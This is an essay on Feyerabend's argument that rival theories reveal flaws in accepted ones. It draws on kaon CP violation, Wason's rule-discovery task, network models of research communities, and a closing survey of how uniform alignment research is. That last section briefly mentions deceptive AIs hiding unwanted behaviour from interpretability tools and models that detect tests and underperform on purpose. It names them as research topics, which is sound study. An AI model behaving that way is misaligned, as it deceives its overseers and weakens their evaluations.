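In 1964 James Christenson, James Cronin, Val Fitch and René Turlay overturned an accepted principle, CP symmetry, without an established rival theory that predicted their result. CP symmetry states that the laws of physics stay the same if one replaces every particle by its antiparticle and reflects the process in a mirror. Physicists had learned in 1957 that mirror reflection alone is not a symmetry of the weak force, which governs many particle decays. After that discovery, the combined symmetry still appeared to hold, according to the Particle Data Group (2016).

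Neutral kaons are unstable particles that physicists make in accelerators. They have a short-lived form, which usually decays into two pions, and a long-lived form, which CP symmetry forbids from decaying this way. By 1961, Cronin recalled, experiments had shown only that two-particle decays made up less than 0.3 per cent of the long-lived kaon's decays.

The team worked at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. According to CERN's *Cronin and Fitch detect a difference between matter and antimatter*, the beam was long enough for the short-lived kaons to decay before they reached the detector, where spark chambers recorded the tracks of charged particles. If a kaon decays into only two pions, their combined momentum points along the beam, and their combined energy and momentum give the kaon's mass. If a third, unseen particle carries away some momentum, the two tracks usually fail one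 of these checks.

CERN Courier reports that the experiment's main purpose was to study regeneration, in which long-lived kaons passing through matter turn partly into short-lived ones. Setting a "new upper limit" on two-pion decays was a secondary aim, but the team instead found 45 ± 9 such decays among 22,700, or about one in 500. That rate is only a little below the earlier limit, so a modest improvement in the apparatus was enough to detect them.

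The experimenters also had a good check on their method. The American Institute of Physics reported in 1964 that they had put two inches of tungsten in the beam to produce short-lived kaons, whose decays into two pions were already known. The masses and spread of angles from these decays matched those from the new ones.

Physicists immediately looked for ways to save the symmetry. John Bell and J. K. Perring, among others, proposed that a weak long-range field from the matter in our galaxy acted differently on kaons and their antiparticles. The asymmetry would then come from the kaons' surroundings, and the laws themselves could still be symmetric. But such a field would have made the rate of two-pion decays rise steeply with the kaons' energy, and experiments at higher energies in 1965 found no such rise.

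Dorfan, Enstrom and colleagues later reported evidence from a different decay, comparing how often long-lived kaons produced positive and negative muons. CP symmetry requires equal rates, but they found a positive-to-negative ratio of 1.0081 ± 0.0027. The uncertainty was about a third of the effect, proportionally larger than in the Brookhaven result, but the measurement did not depend on recognising two-pion decays.

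By the late 1960s, physicists therefore had good reason to reject exact CP symmetry. Makoto Kobayashi and Toshihide Maskawa did not propose the explanation that physicists now accept until 1973. Physicists had suggested several speculative explanations before then, but the case against the symmetry did not depend on any of them succeeding. To reject exact symmetry, a physicist needed only the rough alternative that the symmetry is slightly broken.

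The discovery of CP violation refutes the claim that scientists always need a developed rival to find refuting evidence. It doesn't refute Feyerabend's more cautious claim, because his second premise doesn't hold in this case. A good detector could distinguish what the theory predicted from what happened. CP symmetry is also narrower in scope than phenomenological thermodynamics, and physicists could give it up and keep most of their theory of the weak force.

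### Kline on abandoning a theory

Finding evidence against a theory is different from giving the theory up. Kline (1988), in *On The Intertheoretic Competition Hypothesis*, examines the claim that scientists reject a theory only when they accept a replacement. He attributes the claim's popularity mainly to Kuhn and notes that Feyerabend, unlike Kuhn, did not say it always holds.

Whether scientists need a rival to find evidence against a theory is a separate question from whether they need one to abandon it. They might find refuting evidence without a rival and keep using the theory because they have nothing better, or they might need a rival to find the flaw and then reject both theories. Evidence that scientists rarely abandon a theory without a replacement is weak evidence that they need the replacement to discover what is wrong.

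Kline thinks Kuhn's argument depends on an impossible standard. Any prediction relies on background assumptions, so a failed prediction never proves that the theory is at fault. But scientists can reject a theory without conclusive proof if the background assumptions are extremely probable.

Kline's historical examples are less reassuring. In 1836 the Edinburgh physicist James Forbes tested the idea that gases in the sun's atmosphere cause the dark lines in the sun's spectrum. Light from the sun's edge passes through more of that atmosphere, so he expected more and broader lines there. During an eclipse he saw no difference, and even David Brewster, who had championed the idea, gave it up, though he had no replacement for it. But in 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff also attributed the lines to absorption around the sun, and physicists accepted his explanation. Forbes had misjudged what the idea implied,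 and so had rejected one that was largely right.

Another of Kline's examples is Maxwell, who found that the kinetic theory gave the wrong values for how much heat some gases absorb. He tried giving molecules more complicated internal structures, decided that none would work, and concluded that the theory could not be fixed. But the kinetic theory survived and later explained Brownian motion. Physicists later learned from quantum theory that the error was in the classical mechanics Maxwell had applied to the molecules.

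In Kline's remaining example, which has held up better, Newton rejected the accepted laws of refraction because a prism gave an oblong image instead of a round one. But he offered his own theory of colour almost immediately, so this is a less clear case of rejection without a rival. The examples show that scientists can abandon ideas without having replacements. They also give some support to Feyerabend's claim that a successful alternative makes a refutation stronger, because Kirchhoff's theory and quantum theory showed which assumption had failed.

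### Refutations nobody found

These cases don't show how often theories have flaws that only a rival can reveal, because if nobody develops the rival, the flaw stays hidden and historians see a theory that passed its tests.

Suppose that 100 accepted theories are false, and that scientists refute 60 of them by direct tests. Refuting the other 40 requires a rival theory, and scientists develop the right one for only 10. Historians will then find 70 refutations, of which 10, or 14 per cent, needed a rival, although 40 per cent of the false theories need one. If scientists had developed none of those rivals, historians would find no refutations that needed one, and might conclude that rivals are useless when scientists had in fact neglected to develop them.

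Other biases favour Feyerabend's argument. Historians and philosophers write more about revolutions than about minor hypotheses that failed a test, and revolutions usually involve a successful rival theory. They can also easily conclude that a flaw could be found only with a rival when the rival merely arrived before a direct test was possible. The modern measurements of Brownian particles show that such a test can become practical a century later.

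Chosen examples can refute a universal claim, as the kaon experiment does, but they cannot show how often evidence against a theory can be found only with a rival. Feyerabend acknowledged a similar limit for a different thesis, that the sciences have no common structure. In the introduction to the Chinese edition of *Against Method*, he wrote that historical examples made this thesis plausible but did not establish it.

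A fairer sample would start with anomalies instead of famous refutations. A historian could, for example, trace what happened to every unexplained result listed in the astronomy textbooks of 1900. The list would include Mercury's excess precession and many results that turned out to be errors. This method would reduce the bias towards dramatic endings, but it would still miss any flaw that had not yet produced a recognised anomaly, because counting such flaws requires knowing in advance where they are.

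## Experiments on hypothesis testing and models of research communities

Since 1960, psychologists have used puzzles to study how people test their own guesses. Unlike a historian of science, the experimenter knows the right answer from the start and can count how often people miss it. Philosophers have since simulated communities of researchers on computers, choosing in advance which theory is better.

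### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The British psychologist Peter Wason designed the best-known puzzle as a miniature scientific problem. He told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. He told them whether each triple fitted, and they could announce a rule whenever they felt ready. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

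Most people begin with a narrower guess, such as "even numbers going up by two", and propose triples that fit it.

| Triple proposed | Fits the guess? | Fits Wason's rule? | What happens to the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-8-10 | Yes | Yes | Survives |
| 40-42-44 | Yes | Yes | Survives |
| 1-3-5 | No | Yes | Refuted |
| 2-4-7 | No | Yes | Refuted |
| 6-4-2 | No | No | Survives |

Every triple that fits the narrow guess also fits the wider rule, so someone who proposes only such triples will always hear "yes". These answers seem to support the guess, but the true rule predicts them too, so they don't help to choose between the two, however many there are. The last row shows that a triple that does not fit the guess may also fail to refute it, though the answer "no" still suggests that order matters.

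In Wason's original experiment, as summarised in *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), 6 of the 29 participants announced the right rule at their first attempt and 21 found it eventually. Those who were right first time had proposed about 1.8 triples that broke their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with about 0.25 for those who were wrong. People who were better at the puzzle may also have chosen more varied triples, so this does not prove that the choice of triples made the difference. Later experiments have found similar success rates, with about 20 per cent of people getting the rule right at their first attempt, according to *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025).

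People can refute a guess in this task without a rival theory. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two", tries 1-3-5 on a whim and is told "yes" knows at once that the guess is wrong. The task therefore has little bearing on Feyerabend's claim that some facts cannot be shown to refute a theory without a rival. It is a better test of his more modest claim that rivals suggest where to look.

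### Klayman and Ha on confirming tests

Psychologists often describe Wason's participants as showing confirmation bias, a tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued that this description confuses proposing a case that should fit one's guess, which they called a positive test, with trying to protect the guess. People can use positive tests without wanting to protect the guess, and a positive test can refute it.

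Whether a positive test can expose a wrong guess depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. Suppose the rule had been "even numbers going up by two" and the guess was "increasing numbers". The triple 1-5-9 fits the guess, but the experimenter says "no", which refutes it. Positive tests can also expose the error if the guess and the rule overlap only partly or not at all. They can't expose it if every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule, and Wason chose 2-4-6 to put people in that position.

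Positive tests can even be the better choice when what people are looking for is rare. In a forest with 1,000 kinds of mushroom, 10 of them poisonous, a botanist might have a list of 10 suspects, of which only 5 are poisonous. If she analyses a mushroom from her list, she has a 50 per cent chance of finding a mistake. If she looks for a counterexample among the 990 she thinks safe, her chance with each one is 5 in 990, or about half a per cent.

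The exact second law claims too much, so positive tests could in principle have refuted it, unlike a too-narrow guess such as "even numbers going up by two". The difficulty with the Brownian grain was telling where its energy came from. Wason's participants don't face this difficulty, because the experimenter answers every test truthfully and at once.

### Two rules instead of one

Tweney, Doherty and colleagues (1980) tried several ways to improve performance on Wason's task. Telling people to look for disconfirming evidence changed the triples they proposed but did not make them more successful. In another experiment, the psychologists taught people to consider several hypotheses at each step, and performance became slightly worse.

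Changing the wording of the puzzle did help. The experimenters told people that there were two rules to find, called DAX and MED, and that 2-4-6 was an example of DAX. DAX was Wason's rule, and MED covered every other triple. The experimenters answered each proposed triple with "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". About 60 per cent of people announced the right rule at their first attempt, compared with the usual 20 per cent or so.

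The two versions provide the same information, because "MED" means no more than "not DAX", but they lead people to different tests. Someone might guess that DAX triples are even numbers going up by two and that MED triples are odd numbers going up by two. To check the MED guess, they propose 3-5-7, expecting to hear "MED", but hear "DAX". This positive test of the MED guess has refuted the DAX guess. Tweney and colleagues suggested a related explanation, that people could now connect results with an alternative rule when they would otherwise have treated them as mere errors. Feyerabend thought the kinetic theory similarly gave people an alternative with which to connect the grain's jiggling.

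Later experiments complicated this explanation. Branchini and colleagues describe work by Maggie Gale and Linden Ball, who gave people an example of MED as well as one of DAX. About 75 per cent of people solved the puzzle when the MED example was 6-4-2, compared with about 34 per cent for 9-8-1 and about 20 per cent for 4-4-4, which was no better than in the ordinary task. All of them knew that there was a second rule, but they did much better when the example differed from 2-4-6 only in the direction of the numbers, which was the feature that mattered. This suggests that an arbitrary rival is of little use, and that a good one helps by directing attention to the right feature.

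A second rule may not be necessary either. Branchini and colleagues also review an experiment by Sandrine Rossi and colleagues in which the hidden rule was "decreasing numbers" and the experimenter presented 2-4-6 as a triple that broke it. People tended to guess that the rule was "ascending odd numbers", proposed triples such as 3-5-7, and were told that these did not fit. They received more than four times as many negative answers as people in the ordinary version, and more than half found the rule at their first attempt, although they had not been given a rival rule. Part of the benefit of the two-rule version may therefore come from the unexpected answers it produces.

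Branchini and colleagues tested a simpler aid. They asked one group to list the properties of 2-4-6, work out the opposite of each, and use the opposites to construct new triples. A second group listed only the properties, and a third had no training. Thinking in opposites nearly doubled the success rate. People in the first group repeated the same hypothesis less often and were more likely to notice that the direction of the numbers mattered, though they did not propose more triples.

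Farris and Revlin (1989), in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, separated testing a hypothesis from inventing one. Their students consistently looked for disconfirming evidence when they only had to assess hypotheses that someone else supplied. When they also had to produce the hypotheses, they reasoned from counterfactual alternatives instead. If this is right, people who fail the 2-4-6 task know how to refute a hypothesis, and they fail because they have trouble coming up with another one.

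### Language models on the same task

Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of the puzzle to eleven language models released in 2024 and 2025 (a model tested both with and without a mode that writes out its reasoning before answering counts as two). Each hidden rule was one of four that fitted the starting triple, and a model had up to 45 turns in which to state a guess and propose a triple. Without special instructions, the models' success rates ranged from 6 to 73 per cent. All eleven proposed more triples that fitted their guesses than triples that broke them.

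The two-rule version improved the results of eight of the eleven models. All six that reasoned before answering improved, rising as a group from about 42 per cent to 57 per cent, while the five that answered immediately fell from about 19 per cent to 13 per cent. The second rule seems to have helped only the models that reasoned enough to use it, and may have given the others one more thing to get wrong.

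A model could also improve without proposing more triples that break its guess. When the researchers switched on the reasoning mode of one model, Qwen3-32B, its success rate rose from 33 to 41 per cent, although it proposed far fewer such triples for each one that fitted. Like the human experiments, these used puzzles with short answers and perfectly reliable feedback. Newer models may also behave differently.

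### Zollman's model of a research community

A community can go wrong even if each member tests hypotheses sensibly. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, studied how this might happen, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

In one model, doctors choose between two drugs. They know that the old drug cures half of their patients, but not whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new drug is better, and prescribes it if that belief is above 0.5. After treating some patients, the doctors share their results with the colleagues they are connected to, revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and choose again. Because they already know the old drug's success rate, they learn nothing about which drug is better from patients who take the old one.

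Suppose the new drug really cures 51 per cent of patients, and the doctors think its success rate is either 51 or 49 per cent. Ten doctors each give it to 100 patients and pool the results. On average 510 of the 1,000 patients will recover, but chance produces a typical deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.51 × 0.49) ≈ 15.8.

A shortfall of more than 10 is therefore quite likely, and the better drug will look worse than the old one about 26 per cent of the time.

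Say that only 490 patients recover. Each recovery multiplies the odds that the new drug is better by 51/49, and each failure divides them by the same amount. There are 20 more failures than recoveries, so the odds fall to

(49/51)²⁰ ≈ 0.45

of what they were. A doctor whose belief was 0.6 now has a belief of about 0.4 and returns to the old drug. If all ten doctors do this, nobody collects any more data on the new drug, and the mistake becomes permanent. With 10,000 patients the chance of such a misleading result would have been only about 2 per cent, but the doctors have stopped before reaching that number.

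Less communication can prevent this. If each doctor sees only the results of their own 100 patients, the new drug will look worse to each of them about 42 per cent of the time. Each doctor is then more likely to be misled, but the chance that the drug looks worse to all ten is well below one in a thousand. Someone will almost certainly go on prescribing it, and the results can later persuade the others. In Zollman's simulations, communities in which each researcher talked only to two neighbours in a ring settled on the better method more often than communities in which everybody talked to everybody, but took longer to do so.

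Strong opinions can have the same effect as poor communication. In the example above, a doctor who began with a belief of 0.8 would still have a belief of about 0.64 after the bad results, and would continue. In a 2010 paper, Zollman concluded that a community needs "transient diversity", meaning that its members should disagree for long enough to test the options properly, and then agree.

### How narrow the effect is

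The 26 per cent in the example is the chance that one batch of results is misleading. The proportion of communities that end up wrong is much smaller, because some researchers usually have strong enough beliefs to carry on. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor ran Zollman's model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings and found that the benefit of less communication mostly disappears (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017).

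Zollman had set the better method's success rate at 50.1 per cent, against 50 per cent for the other. With so small a difference, the better method would look worse about 42 per cent of the time even after 10,000 pooled trials. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the ring's advantage shrank to less than 2 percentage points when the better method succeeded 51 per cent of the time. They found no difference at 52.5 per cent and above.

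Larger communities also gained little from having fewer connections. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected communities found the better method in 99.12 per cent of runs, and rings found it in all of them. But the fully connected communities took an average of 20 rounds, while the rings took 1,977. Few fields would accept such a long delay to avoid an error that occurs less than 1 per cent of the time.

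Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that less communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the methods are nearly equal, the community is small, or each batch of data is small. They also think limiting communication is an odd remedy, because researchers would be ignoring some of their data when good data are already scarce. A community could instead require more evidence before it drops a method, or have some members keep working on the method that looks worse. Both measures preserve the alternative while letting everyone see all the results.

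The criticism leaves Zollman's later conclusion about diversity largely intact. Rosenstock and colleagues found that all the models they discussed needed some period of disagreement. In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) likewise treat reduced communication as only one of several ways to stop a community from settling on a theory too early, and compare it with changes in the community's size, the strength of its members' initial beliefs and the way they learn.

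In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of the field, Zollman (2025) accepts that diversity has little value when a problem is easy. He also reports several experiments in which people searched for good solutions while connected in different networks. Limiting the information they shared sometimes improved the group's results, so the effect occurs in people as well as in computer models. But he stresses the drawbacks of diversity. A researcher who explores an unpromising option bears the burden alone, while everyone benefits from what is learned, so individuals will tend to explore too little. The measures that preserve disagreement also delay agreement, and some of them tend to divide a community into hostile camps. Wu and O'Connor (2021) raise a similar concern about communities that are slow to agree on a successful theory.

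One of the measures Zollman lists is confirmation bias. In simulations by Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor, a moderate amount of it improved a group's learning, because biased researchers gave up on their preferred options more slowly. A stronger bias divided the group permanently. Confirmation bias, which can keep someone from solving Wason's puzzle, might therefore help a research community, but only if its members favour different theories.

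*What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* argues that models like these do not justify conclusions about actual research unless their results hold up under further robustness tests. Rosenstock and colleagues show how easily a result can depend on one number.

Even where Zollman's effect is real, it supports a different argument from Feyerabend's. The doctors in Zollman's model know the old drug's success rate exactly, and the new drug does not help them find a fault in it. The danger is that they will abandon a good rival after unlucky early results. The kinetic theory might have been abandoned in a similar way after Exner's measurements, although more data of the same kind would not have corrected Exner's mistake. This danger is a good reason to keep working on a rival, but it would be just as good a reason if direct tests could find every flaw in T.

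### Communities that hold two theories

*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) presents a model built with Feyerabend's argument in mind. Simulated researchers choose between two old theories of burning. In the phlogiston theory, a burning substance releases something called phlogiston and should become lighter, while in the oxygen theory it takes in oxygen and should become heavier. "Pluralist" researchers keep a separate set of beliefs under each theory and assign each theory a probability. "Monist" researchers have a single set of estimates for what they will observe and assign no probabilities to theories.

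In one simulation, 16 pluralists first see burning substances lose weight and come to favour phlogiston. After 80 rounds, the substances begin to gain weight. The pluralists become uncertain for a while, then switch to oxygen. Monists only adjust their estimates when they face new evidence.

Another simulation has four well-informed researchers and 20 who receive very weak evidence of the change. When the researchers tell each other how strongly they favour each theory, the 20 soon adopt the oxygen theory. When they share only what they expect to observe under each theory, the 20 do not reach the same confidence by the end. Two groups can also keep favouring different theories while exchanging predictions, if one group observes the substances' weight and the other observes only how much gas the substances absorb.

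Hallgren and colleagues conclude that models of science need pluralist agents. Their simulations usefully illustrate the difference between revising an estimate and rejecting a theory. But the contrast between pluralists and monists is largely built into the model, because monists assign no probabilities to theories and so could not switch theories whatever they observed. Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether it helps to keep a theory that currently looks worse, and that their simulated researchers neither choose experiments nor invent alternatives.

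Experiments with groups of language models have given mixed results. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) compared temporary dissent with continual debate. The behavior of groups built on GPT-4o mini largely fit the idea of transient diversity. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, dissent was useful only when the models revised their beliefs as well as producing more varied answers.

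*The Weight of Teamwork* (2026) had language models search for scientific laws in 100 problems. Models working independently produced a median of 8.5 distinct formulas per problem, compared with 7 when they were all connected to each other and 2 when they were connected in a ring. Zollman's model would predict more variety in the ring than in the fully connected network. Changes in the number of distinct formulas were almost unrelated to changes in the quality of the results for two of the three networks, and only weakly related for the third. This analysis was exploratory, but it is a reason not to assume that a group with more ideas will find better ones.

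### Rivals nobody has thought of

In the two-rule task, the experimenters tell people that a second rule exists and give it a name. Zollman gives his researchers both methods at the start, and Hallgren and colleagues supply both theories. In Feyerabend's hardest case, however, T has a flaw and nobody has yet thought of the rival that would reveal it.

MED is also a much weaker rival than the ones Feyerabend had in mind, because it is just everything that DAX excludes. The equivalent rival to phenomenological thermodynamics would be only the claim that the second law is sometimes false, and nobody could have calculated from that how far a grain should move in a minute.

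Wason's original version is closer to the hard case in one respect, because people have to think of "increasing numbers" for themselves. Most fail to at first, even though the idea is simple and 2-4-6 is an obvious example of it. Of these studies, the experiment in which Tweney and colleagues taught people to consider several hypotheses comes closest to testing Feyerabend's advice to proliferate theories, and its result is discouraging. People told to produce more hypotheses can do so and still come up with only variations on the one they started with.

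The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have the same difficulty with their most fundamental theories. They often support a theory by eliminating its competitors, which is reliable only if they have considered the true theory. He used historical cases to argue that they often had not. Scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that later scientists took seriously or adopted, even though these alternatives fitted the evidence of the time about as well as the accepted theory. Stanford called this the problem of unconceived alternatives, and inferred that today's scientists are probably overlooking some too.

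One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin's theory of inheritance. Darwin proposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. On this theory, the parent's body produces the child's features. Francis Galton later suggested that parent and child resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered a common cause of this kind, although his evidence did not rule it out.

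Stanford's argument about rivals nobody has thought of gives a reason to be less confident that T is true. It does not require that any known fact counts against T, because those rivals may fit the same facts equally well. Feyerabend argues that inventing a rival can turn a known fact into evidence against T. If both are right, scientists may already have observations that would refute some of their accepted theories, but be unable to recognise them as evidence against those theories.

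Brownian motion is only a partial example of this, because the kinetic theory was already well known when Gouy did his experiments. But nobody had yet thought of the prediction about displacement.

Stanford can count only the alternatives that somebody eventually conceived, so he cannot measure how many remain unconceived. His critics have also questioned whether the past is a good guide. Science now employs far more people than in Darwin's time, with better training and methods, so scientists today might overlook fewer possibilities. Stanford has replied that the growth of professional science may have had the opposite effect. Researchers who depend on grants and their peers' approval have good reason to choose projects that their colleagues already find plausible, so a large community may explore a narrower range of theories than the smaller communities of the past did.

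## How uniform alignment research is

Stanford's worry about grants and peer approval could apply to alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The field is young and depends heavily on a few companies and funders. But Feyerabend's argument gives special cause for concern only if nearly everyone in the field works from the same basic assumptions.

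Most alignment research falls into a few lines of work. Some researchers train models to behave better, for example by rewarding answers that people approve of or by writing principles for a model to follow. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to find out what it has learned. Others run evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or deception. Control researchers design safeguards that would hold even if a model were working against its developers. Smaller groups work on using AI systems to supervise other AI systems, or on mathematical theories of how agents behave.

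### Many agendas, few rivals

The most detailed recent survey of the field is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a project of the research firm Arb that covers the year to November 2025. According to its *Methodology*, the team sorted the year's papers and posts into about 70 research agendas, which are clusters of work with similar methods or aims, or by the same circle of people. The review's numbers are only rough guides, because the team spent only about two hours on each entry, and a commenter from one listed company complained that the titles given for the company's three outputs were invented.

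Seventy research agendas may differ less than their number suggests. Suppose ten groups each try to read a model's goals from its internal activity. They can use different techniques and criticise each other's results while all assuming that the activity contains goals that can be read. If that assumption is false, all ten are wrong, and their disagreements may never reveal it. The same is true of ten groups that infer a model's goals from its behaviour in tests. Feyerabend's argument concerns rival theories that deny such an assumption.

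A few of the agendas do. The table compares them with three of the larger ones, using Shallow Review's staff estimates in full-time equivalents.

| Agenda | Staff | What it assumes or denies |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Over 500 | Assumes that adjusting a model's outputs in training can make it safe enough |
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | Assumes that researchers can break a model into parts and work out what each one computes |
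| Sparse coding | 50–100 | Assumes that a model's internal activity breaks down into concepts people can interpret |
| High-Actuation Spaces | 1–10 | Denies that methods for reading today's models will still work if later AI runs on a different kind of hardware |
| Aligning what? | 5–10 | Denies that the individual AI agent is always the right thing to align |
| Aligning to context | 5 | Denies that alignment should start from separately stated goals or rules |

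The three dissenting agendas have between 11 and 25 people in total, and probably fewer, since at least one group appears under two of them. The two interpretability agendas in the table have 150 to 300. The dissenters also seem some way from having theories that could serve as T′. Perrin had a formula for how far a grain should move, whereas researchers working on High-Actuation Spaces hope to infer a system's goals without depending on how the hardware represents them, and intend to use category theory, a branch of mathematics, to guarantee that this works.

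The review team also judged which of 13 problems each agenda would help to solve if it succeeded. Shallow Review's *Orthodox Problems* lists 29 agendas for the problem that goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations, 26 for the problem that a superintelligent system could fool its human supervisors, and 24 for the difficulty of specifying human values. These three problems account for about 62 per cent of all matches between agendas and problems. Some of the other ten have only one agenda or none. The list of problems comes from a 2023 post by one researcher, known as davidad, and represents what the review calls the "orthodox" view of the field. The list can show how effort is spread within that view, but an agenda that rejected the view altogether might match none of the 13 problems.

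### What alignment researchers believe

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the views of about 125 alignment researchers. They generally did not think that current research was on track to solve alignment, or that it covered the plausible approaches well. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, and least enthusiastic about theory. They also predicted each other's preferences accurately, which suggests that they know which topics are popular.

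Almost all of the sample came from a post on LessWrong, an internet forum popular with alignment researchers, so the survey probably missed many researchers in universities and companies who aren't part of that community. The survey's sponsor, AE Studio, works on what it calls neglected approaches, so it had an interest in finding that the field neglects some. The phrase "plausible approaches" could also refer to untried techniques as easily as to rival theories.

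More recent polls asked about an assumption directly. In 2026 CaML, a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, put 15 questions to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, and it reports the results in *What is the alignment community thinking*. An average of about 96 people answered each question. Of those who voted on whether deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, 84 per cent agreed. A panel of 14 researchers was more evenly split, averaging +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5.

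Neither group is representative of the field. Anyone on the forum could vote, and a critic pointed out that about half of the panel worked mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme future suffering. Still, the answers suggest that not everyone trusts interpretability. But people can doubt an assumption without having a rival to it. Most of these voters expected the tools to fail against a deceptive system, which doesn't mean they had a theory of what such a system would do or where its goals would be if researchers could not find them.

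### Culture, funding and employers

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one. They trace its founding ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources; longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future; and the study of threats to human survival. Members pick up and spread these ideas through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The paper argues that they share both values and ways of producing knowledge.

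The study describes one community in detail and deliberately excludes parallel ones, so it does not measure how much alignment research takes place outside that community. People who share a culture can also disagree about theory. The physicists who argued over Bohm's work, for example, went to the same conferences. But a shared culture affects which disagreements people discuss, and it may leave some of the most basic assumptions unquestioned.

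Alignment researchers have outside critics but rarely work with them. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, classifying each paper by its keywords. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one field, and that 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two.

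AI ethics may not be the kind of rival Feyerabend wanted. Safety researchers often blame a failure on a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame the institutions and historical inequalities that shaped the system. Roytburg and Miller consider these perspectives complementary. If they are right, the theories do not contradict each other, and neither can serve as T′ for the other. The measure is also imperfect, because it leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much alignment work appears, and because just over half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both camps.

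Funding is easier to trace than what researchers believe. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Excluding evaluations, Shallow Review lists 62 agendas and names Coefficient Giving as a supporter of at least 17 of them. Coefficient Giving also paid for that review and is Transformer's main funder, so two of the best sources on the field's uniformity are describing the influence of their own funder.

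A dominant funder can narrow a field or widen it. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP research areas* (2025), a guide for grant applicants, lists 21 areas, marks some as favourites and warns that others face a high bar. An applicant with an unusual theory would have good reason to present it as a contribution to a favoured area. But 21 areas is a broad list, and a funder that wanted rival theories could pay for them. The $205 million does not show one funder's share of alignment funding, because it includes work beyond alignment and leaves out what companies spend on their own research.

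That spending is probably large. Shallow Review estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment "in some sense", mostly in the teams at AI companies that adjust models after their initial training. No other agenda in the review has an estimate nearly as high. These teams also make products, so the number depends on how much of their work counts as alignment. The review has no comparable figure for the share of all alignment research done inside companies.

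Outsiders may never see some of that research. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer anonymously that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people took on. This is one person's account of one company, but if it is typical, company researchers have tried a wider variety of research than their published papers show, and companies discourage some projects before they start.

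### Whether there is a theory to protect

A sceptic could object that Feyerabend's argument does not apply to alignment research, because the field has no theory comparable to phenomenological thermodynamics, which had precise laws and decades of success. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning, and *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds that researchers who would accept a broad definition of their field often work with a narrower one.

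Researchers also disagree about how hard the problem is. Shallow Review guesses which case each agenda is designed for. Excluding evaluations, it assigns 21 agendas to an average case, 16 to a pessimistic case and 14 to the worst case. Someone who expects ordinary training to be nearly sufficient and someone who expects the model to be deceiving its developers have different theories of what training produces.

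Some alignment research also tests the field's own assumptions. Researchers who use evaluations have to assume that a model behaves in tests much as it will elsewhere. Other researchers study whether models can tell that they are being tested, and whether they deliberately underperform on tests. These studies test the assumption directly, in the sense used for T, and nobody seems to forbid them.

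This is a good reply to anyone who claims that alignment researchers enforce the consistency condition. It is less reassuring about their choice of work. Researchers need some assumption to run an experiment, so an assumption can determine which experiments they run even if many of them doubt it. If a few hundred people build tools for reading a model's internal activity and perhaps a dozen work out what to expect if the tools cannot work, a flaw in the assumption behind the tools could stay hidden for a long time, even if nobody defends that assumption.

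Alignment researchers probably hold a range of beliefs, but their effort is closer to uniform. The field has a shared culture and a dominant philanthropic funder, and very few people are developing alternatives to its most common assumptions. Even this is uncertain, because we can learn little from estimates of how many people work on each agenda about what those people would accept as evidence that they were wrong.

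### The case for concentration

Perhaps the field already has too many agendas. Excluding evaluations, 51 agendas have a staff estimate, and 17 of those have ten people or fewer, including every theoretical agenda with an estimate. Groups that small may struggle to develop a rival theory to the standard that Oriti sets, and splitting the field further might produce more ideas that never reach it.

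Researchers who expect very capable AI soon have little time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. A close community saves time because people already know whom to trust. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been recruiting for a new team, said he had to vet strangers but could just message someone he knew. Recruiting this way also makes it harder for someone with an unfamiliar theory to join.

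Better checking may also require concentrating several teams on the same question. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls for teams to try to replicate and break each other's results, because alignment has to guard against rare disasters, not just do well on average. This could expose many errors without any rival theory, and Shallow Review reports that technical critiques are somewhat rare, though it admits it probably missed many.

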